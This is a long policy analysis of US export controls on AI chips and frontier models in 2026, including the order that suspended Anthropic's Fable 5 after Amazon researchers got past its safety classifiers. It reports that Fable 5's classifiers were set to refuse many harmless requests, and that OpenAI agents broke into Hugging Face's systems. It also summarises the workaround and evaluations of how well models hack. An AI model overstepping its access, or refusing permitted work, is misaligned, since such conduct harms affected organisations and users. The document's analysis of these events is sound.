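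A year later Huang admitted under oath that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said that Nvidia had obeyed export law, had never knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed, though it was still investigating. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying and cited reports that Megaspeed's chips had turned up at data centers in Shanghai. Nvidia's general counsel gave House investigators testimony that contradicted parts of Huang's. Export law treats willfully avoiding knowledge as having it, so whether anyone at Nvidia broke the law may depend on what the company avoided finding out.

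Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. A Republican senator wants the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

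### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or know-how. It reversed that position with an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's press release (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. That wording suggests that the Commerce Department did not want the rule, since Bessent had reportedly led cabinet criticism of Lutnick's enforcement.

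Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if they know it will provide more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a press estimate of about 750. About 215 Blackwell Ultra chips would reach the limit.

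Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s in Malaysia and 300 more in Indonesia. If the two data centers share their workloads, they count as linked, and their combined 12.7 million TPP requires a license. If they operate separately, each falls below the limit.

The limit still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 chips could complete in about five months. But a cluster the size of DeepSeek's would score 32 million, and Chinese developers who want to match the newest American models need far more than that.

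Data-center operators are also responsible under the rule, even if they had no part in importing the chips. An operator that already rents significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a license. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data center can't or won't identify its customers, the exporter must presume that the sale is forbidden.

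The one exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content. A Chinese video app can rent any number of chips to choose which clips to show, provided it doesn't use them to generate new material.

The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is an American company or is owned by one. Like the trusted-company exemption in the GAIN AI Act, this exception favors the big American cloud companies, though their foreign data centers are still subject to the limit on renting to Chinese customers.

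WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all this. The export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS itself had supported a bill to extend the law to cloud services, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS may still change the rule, which is open for comment until January 19, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

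This limit applies to total computing power, so chip improvements won't carry products past it as they did with the computer limits. Instead, they will make it tighter, because ordinary commercial customers will want more computing power each year and more of them will need a license. Cloud companies will therefore have a growing reason to ask for a higher limit.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA. At their autumn rate, licensed sales to China would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is even roughly right, Chinese companies were a much bigger market for Nvidia when they rented foreign data centers than when they bought chips under license. Kress replied that the rules would not reduce Nvidia's revenue because other customers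 were waiting for the chips.

As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing a Chinese customer costs it little in the short run, which helps explain how the government could impose such a broad restriction. Commercial pressure to loosen it should return when supply catches up with demand.

### Three bills not yet law

The administration wrote the remote-access rule and could withdraw it. Congress was meanwhile trying to put stricter limits into law through three bills attached to the annual defense authorization act.

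| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, let Congress block licenses for advanced chips and restrict remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines, then impose the limits on foreign companies |

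Eastland reports that the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The final text was not public on December 4. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would bind a future president more than it would change current policy. As described, it would still allow licenses for the H200.

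A server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, since networks often cause delays, but a chip that never replies as quickly as it should from its registered address would prompt an inspection. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose the method of verifying location.

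The Senate's version of the defense bill contained all three measures by the second week of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, so the scandal did not create them. But the GAIN AI Act had reached the same stage in 2025 and failed. This time House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, spoke of a "developing consensus" for limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The White House added the remote-access provisions to the AI Overwatch Act and gave technical advice on the Match Act, though it endorsed neither bill.

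The scandal discredited the industry's best lobbyist, much as a scandal had discredited the satellite makers in 1998. The November elections may also have mattered. Democrats won both chambers and take over in January, so Republicans had reason to settle the terms before then. Nvidia had less to defend in China than a year or two before, and had already told investors to expect no revenue from licensed sales there.

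On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to put the three bills in the final defense package. The House and Senate still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it, so none of the three bills was law on December 4. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group works on AI safety, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted the military spending.

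If the bills pass, BIS will still issue the licenses and check the shipments. Members of both parties say BIS has too few experts, and for most of 2026 it approved chip sales that Congress was trying to stop.

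## Export controls on AI models: the eighteen-day order of June 2026

The chip rules limit the machines that train and run AI models. Models are harder to treat as exports, because a company can sell access to a model worldwide while keeping it on its own computers. The American government has tried twice to control models directly. In 2025 it issued a rule on copies of the most powerful models but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, then lifted the order eighteen days later.

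### The unenforced control on weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model without the developer. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, known mainly for its limits on chips, also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), this requirement applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Ten thousand H100 chips running at full speed on 16-bit numbers would take about 117 days to do that many.

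BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much computing had gone into training it. The limit would therefore have risen automatically whenever a developer in any country released a better open-weight model, whereas presidents had to keep raising the computer limits of the 1990s. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could also send their own models' weights abroad without a license, except to countries under an American arms embargo, so an American developer could have gone on serving most of its foreign customers.

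In May 2025 the Commerce Department decided not to enforce the control on weights or the limits on chips, but it did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the announcement of this decision was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that they might later be held accountable for ignoring it. When the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it used a different legal power.

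### From release to order in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending software against hackers. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to keep it from helping with cyberattacks. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set them to refuse many harmless requests too.

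The company said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities.

That week researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models through the cloud, found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling the government's response to the Mythos models because of the threat of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

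On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the department requiring a license to give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

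BIS had used such letters before, including to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025, but normally to block exports to particular buyers or countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

### Two accounts of the danger

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability and said the company had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the government was concerned that the workaround gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. By this account, Anthropic had put one of the most capable hacking tools in existence within the public's reach and then responded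 badly when officials warned it. Anthropic had made this concern somewhat more credible by repeatedly saying that models of this class were too dangerous for general release.

The company disputed nearly every part of that account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration the company had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, so recalling models over such narrow flaws would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent legal process for doing so.

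According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable models found the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

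If those tests are right, the workaround gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran them itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and the government published no evidence of its own. Officials also had only a day to judge how serious the flaw was. A narrow flaw and a general one can look alike at first, and waiting a week for tests would have been a poor choice if the flaw was general.

Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on how the government could use its models. The suspicion is hard to dismiss, since Jassy had expressed concern about every developer and only Anthropic received a letter. But the White House soon asked OpenAI to hold back its own new model, GPT-5.6, which fits less well with that suspicion.

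### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter covered sending the models out of the country, which is an ordinary export, and releasing them to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export". Neither clearly describes what happens when somebody in London or Chicago types a question to Fable 5. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the United States.

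The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology was not a release unless the technology was actually revealed. A Fable 5 user sees only the reply, never the weights, the design or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds it a considerable stretch to call the exchange a release. BIS had also long held that selling computing power over the internet was a service outside its rules. The case for a release is much stronger when a foreign engineer at Anthropic handles the weights directly.

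The government could answer that a model's replies gradually reveal the model. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this with its models. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule leaves out the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

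Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another argument, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled product. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, the letter required a license for the two models and did not name any answers or products.

The provisions Commerce cited raised further doubts. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Another fits better, because it allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption for software that is already widely distributed. The Treasury Department's sanctions cover some cloud services, but the law behind them exempts "informational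 materials". This exception resembles the free-speech argument that programmers made against the encryption controls.

On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued in Washington over the order. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which left the legal question open.

### Who objected, and what Anthropic stood to lose

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

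Security experts published an open letter about the order, and officials, policy specialists and foreign governments argued over whether it was prudent or a dangerous precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that no journal had reviewed, that businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They argue that countries without a leading AI developer now have to treat access as something Washington can withdraw within days.

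Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. Prospective investors had now seen the government take the company's best products off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI and Google could win customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, but they had reason to worry that they would receive the next letter. Amazon also lost, because its cloud customers could no longer use the models, so it probably did not report the flaw for commercial advantage.

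### The terms of the return

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. The department dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named American companies and government agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. This is trusted-partner access, in which a seller or government releases a product only to users it has approved. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the letter.

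Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the behavior in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 now refused harmless requests more often during routine programming, and a weaker Claude model answered them instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

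The company also promised the government four things:

- earlier access to new models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release;
- prompt warning of serious workarounds and patterns of misuse;
- staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research;
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was already happening, because Anthropic had let the government test its models before release for almost two years. But the promises gave officials a regular role in the company's release process, which the order alone could not have done.

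Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a common way to rate workarounds on four criteria: how much ability a workaround adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion resembles the test for foreign availability, because a workaround scores low if weaker models can already do the same thing. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on this criterion.

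### Pressure, repair or an order too broad to keep

Relief went first to American organizations using Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, which had few users. If commercial and allied pressure had ended the order, relief should have gone first to those who had lost the most, such as Fable 5's foreign customers and the British government. Britain asked for relief within days and was refused. British users got Fable 5 back along with everyone else in the general lifting on June 30.

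The repair of Fable 5's safeguards explains the sequence of events better. The order followed a report of a flaw in Fable 5, and the model came back after Anthropic had fixed the flaw and officials had tested the fix. But if other models could already do everything described in Amazon's report, the repair removed little danger. The repair also does not explain the release of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with. For that model, officials first relied on limiting who could use it.

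The order's breadth must also have made it hard to keep. It barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers from the models they worked on, and in practice it took a leading American product away from Americans. Lutnick's letter of June 26 fixed the first problem. If breadth had been the government's only concern, however, it could have kept the order for China and Russia and lifted it for everyone else, rather than dropping it entirely.

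The repair and the promises probably explain why the government was willing to lift the order, and the order's breadth explains much of the hurry. Commercial pressure seems to have worked on Anthropic more than on the government. In the earlier cases, companies responded to losses by lobbying, often for years. Anthropic was losing its newest products while preparing to sell shares, so it had a strong reason to accept terms quickly, and it made concessions within three weeks. The government's private reasoning remains unknown, so complaints from large customers may have counted for more than the public record suggests.

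The White House used its new influence on OpenAI the same month, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, which Sobhan (2026) describes as vetted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI complied without a license requirement but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Access remained limited to those partners until July.

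### Kimi K3 as a substitute

A foreigner who loses access to an American model can switch to one with open weights. On July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to release its weights on July 27. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

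The assessors gave the models 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got in turning them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. The most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The assessors also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

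| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 vulnerabilities | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

These figures put Kimi K3 well behind the closed models, but they show that an open-weight model can sometimes complete an attack on a weakly defended network without human help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in about 15 percent of such tests. The assessors switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests.

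Whether Kimi K3 would have undermined the June order depends on which abilities the order was meant to keep from foreigners. On Anthropic's account, the danger came from the abilities in Amazon's report, which foreigners could already get because Kimi K2.7 had reproduced the demonstration. On the government's account, it came from the abilities of Mythos 5, which no open-weight model offered in June and Kimi K3 did not supply in July. Foreign supply was therefore a good argument against the order only on Anthropic's account.

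Running Kimi K3 also takes substantial hardware. Its weights fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, forty times as much as those of a model with 70 billion parameters. A government or a large company can afford the chips, and a smaller buyer can rent them.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries hedge against another American order by using open-weight models, negotiating guarantees of access and cooperating regionally. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for leading AI systems, so few other countries could train a rival to Mythos 5. A country that adopts Kimi K3 for this reason replaces its dependence on an American company with software from a Chinese one, Moonshot AI, although Moonshot can't take back downloaded copies.

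### Access at the end of 2026

A November 2026 regulation formally removed the Diffusion Rule, along with its control on model weights, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The regulation also restricts renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies, and it covers some AI services. A data center outside the United States may need a license to rent computing power to a company that trains or provides AI models for a Chinese one. According to WilmerHale, the regulation also gives BIS a new power to issue is-informed letters.

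By then, developers themselves applied most of the limits on the strongest models. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to chosen partners before the June order, and afterward it kept consulting the government about adding more partners, including foreign ones. Axios reported that in September OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The public could use a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. These arrangements cost a developer much less than an export ban, because it can keep selling the rest of the model to everyone.

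Some customers inside the United States faced a different restriction. In late September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold one of the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court had struck down another in August, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling. While that designation stands, contractors that use its models in government work risk breaching their contracts.

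## Does the commercial value of frontier AI make lasting restriction unsustainable?

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If commercial demand weakens restrictions, then limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, should be among the hardest to keep. Yet developers impose many of these limits on themselves, and some have asked for more.

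### The argument that restriction cannot last

Kuttner wrote around 1990 that attempts to control high technology were increasingly futile. A similar argument about frontier AI has four premises:

1. Developers earn so much from frontier AI that a broad restriction would cost them billions of dollars.
2. Customers reorganize their work around the models, so a restriction harms more businesses every year.
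3. Developers and their customers can press their case in Washington better than the public that a restriction protects.
4. Buyers who lose access can switch to models from elsewhere, so the restriction stops working while its costs continue.

If all four claims are true, officials will eventually give up any restriction they impose. Woodward and Rogoyski, who write about countries that rely on American AI, supply much of the material on dependence and substitutes. Leading the Future, a political spending network funded by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, runs the main campaign for light regulation in American politics.

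### The money at stake

The Anthropic figures below come from its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, as reported in BOL News' *Anthropic IPO* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026).

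| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| Customers | 11,900 that pay $100,000 or more a year | 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing |
| Stock market listing | November 2026 | planned for 2027 |

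Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $70 billion, but the company's finance chief has since said it was about $50 billion at the end of that month.

Anthropic's computing commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it must pay most of them whether or not it uses the capacity. It would still owe that money if a restriction cut its sales. Its suppliers are investing heavily too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

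Anthropic's listing raised a record $81 billion, and a private sale of shares brought the total to $107 billion. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that AI companies have accounted for nearly three-quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, the main American share index. Americans with retirement savings in index funds therefore have a small stake in the industry. Few of them will lobby over it, but if a restriction lowers share prices, voters can see that cost immediately.

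### How dependence raises the cost

The strongest argument that commercial value makes lasting restriction unsustainable is that customers come to depend on the models. If the government withdraws a model, an insurer that began using it last month can return to its old routine, but not once it has rebuilt its claims department around the model and no longer employs the people who used to do the work.

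The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months. The company told investors that people who use Claude on their own often persuade their employers to adopt it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

The order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June lasted eighteen days. Stopping all of the company's sales for that long would have cost it about $2.3 billion at that quarter's average revenue, or about $4 billion at October's rate. Anthropic's actual loss was smaller because its other models stayed available, but its customers also had losses.

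Customers have alternatives to closed models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13 percent of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, which suggests that customers moved simpler work to cheap models and kept paying for the best ones where quality mattered.

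Opponents of restricting a frontier model can argue that the restriction would ruin customers who depend on the model, or that it would be pointless because substitutes exist. Both are unlikely to be true of the same model, which weakens the argument that commercial value makes lasting restriction unsustainable. If customers can switch easily, the restriction does them little harm. If they can't, it hurts them, but it also keeps the technology from the people the government wanted to exclude, which gives its defenders a reason to keep it. The developer loses sales either way, as American encryption companies did in the 1990s.

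### What the political money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Public First, which supports stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

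The network that wanted more regulation spent more, with help from a company that the regulation would cover. Under the theory of concentrated interests, we would expect the opposite if the whole industry had the same interest. The outside spending was also small compared with the $166 million spent by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

The spending had mixed results. In June Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. But the fight mobilized supporters of regulation and angered OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future still had $34 million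 in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These numbers are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its support also didn't guarantee that candidates would agree with its donors. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules that the donors opposed.

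The networks disagree mainly about whether Congress should replace state AI laws with one national system, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Congress's procedures make existing law hard to change. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block it. This mostly helps developers now, because federal law restricts AI models very little, but the same procedures would protect a restriction if Congress enacted one. The satellite makers waited more than a decade for Congress to undo its 1998 vote. An agency can reverse its own rules much faster, as BIS has repeatedly done with AI chips.

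### When restriction pays

Commercial value gives developers reasons to support some restrictions. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product without paying to develop it, so a closed developer will spend money to keep the weights secret. This protection becomes more valuable as the model's revenue grows.

Commercial value gives a company reason to protect its model weights, but only up to what it could lose itself, which may be much less than the harm a thief could do to others. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. By that measure, the commercial incentive had not produced enough security, though companies may have improved since.

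A narrow restriction can also spare most customers. Belfield argues that training frontier models is so expensive that governments need to regulate only five to ten companies. They could, for example, apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold would have to keep rising, as the computer limits did, and Belfield expects governments to raise it so that it still covers only a few models. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which is 2,000 times the 10^26 threshold.

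Filters on hacking requests also spare most customers, as regional jamming of GPS spared civilians outside a war zone.

Finally, a disaster could cost a developer more than a restriction would. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A smaller incident has already hurt OpenAI. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's stock market listing afterward, and California sued in November, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

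### What voters said

Incidents like this one also made restriction more popular. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI, in NDTV Profit's wording, "will harm society more than it will help". Other exit polling found that 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

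The second result probably overstates how much voters care about restricting models. It combines AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. A voter can also call several issues major factors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that other polls found voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The NBC question measures pessimism about AI, but a person can expect AI to do harm without supporting any particular rule.

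Opposition to data centers threatens the industry's plans more than general unease about AI does. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data center construction. People living near a proposed site can see what they stand to lose and are few enough to organize, advantages that usually belong to companies. Their votes don't limit what models may do, but enough of them could slow construction of the computers used for training.

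Technology shares fell after the election because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. About two weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares at a higher price than it had planned, and by early December they were 45 percent above the sale price. Investors apparently thought Congress would regulate the company without hurting its sales much.

### Companies that ask for restraint

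In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged AI developers to slow work on the most advanced models and let outside auditors examine safety incidents. Anthropic committed on its own to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

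On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures by itself limits what a company may build or sell. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

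Amodei's essay deserves the same suspicion as a lobbyist's warning about lost sales. He published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic was having a difficult quarter against its competitors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A general slowdown would have hurt the leader most. Regulation could also protect established companies, since large developers can afford compliance more easily than newcomers.

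Warnings of danger can also be good publicity. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers use them to attract attention while raising enormous sums. Anthropic's prospectus repeats many of the warnings, but that is weak evidence that they are sincere, because disclosing a risk helps protect a company if investors sue later.

The losses a company accepts are better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic lost government business because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That shows it will sometimes accept a loss on principle, although the dispute had nothing to do with the pace of development. Anthropic has accepted evaluators but has not offered to slow down alone. Later in September it released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model on sale. It still supported an industry-wide slowdown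 after regaining the lead, so the essay was probably not just a tactical response to a bad quarter.

OpenAI's positions are harder to reconcile. Altman endorsed restraint, but Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict regulation. Brockman withdrew his second donation under pressure from employees, who appear to have had a more immediate effect on this point than the government.

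### Sales to rival states

If the argument is right, the United States will gradually allow more sales to rival states, because China is a large market. The H200 approval of December 2025 fits that prediction, but the later limit on renting chips abroad and the bills before Congress do not.

Domestic demand for frontier AI helped make the return to restriction possible. Anthropic told investors that it competes for computing power with richer companies, which gives it a commercial reason to support limits that Nvidia opposes. The prediction that commercial value will make lasting restriction unsustainable may still prove right once the chip shortage ends.

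### Public access to dangerous functions

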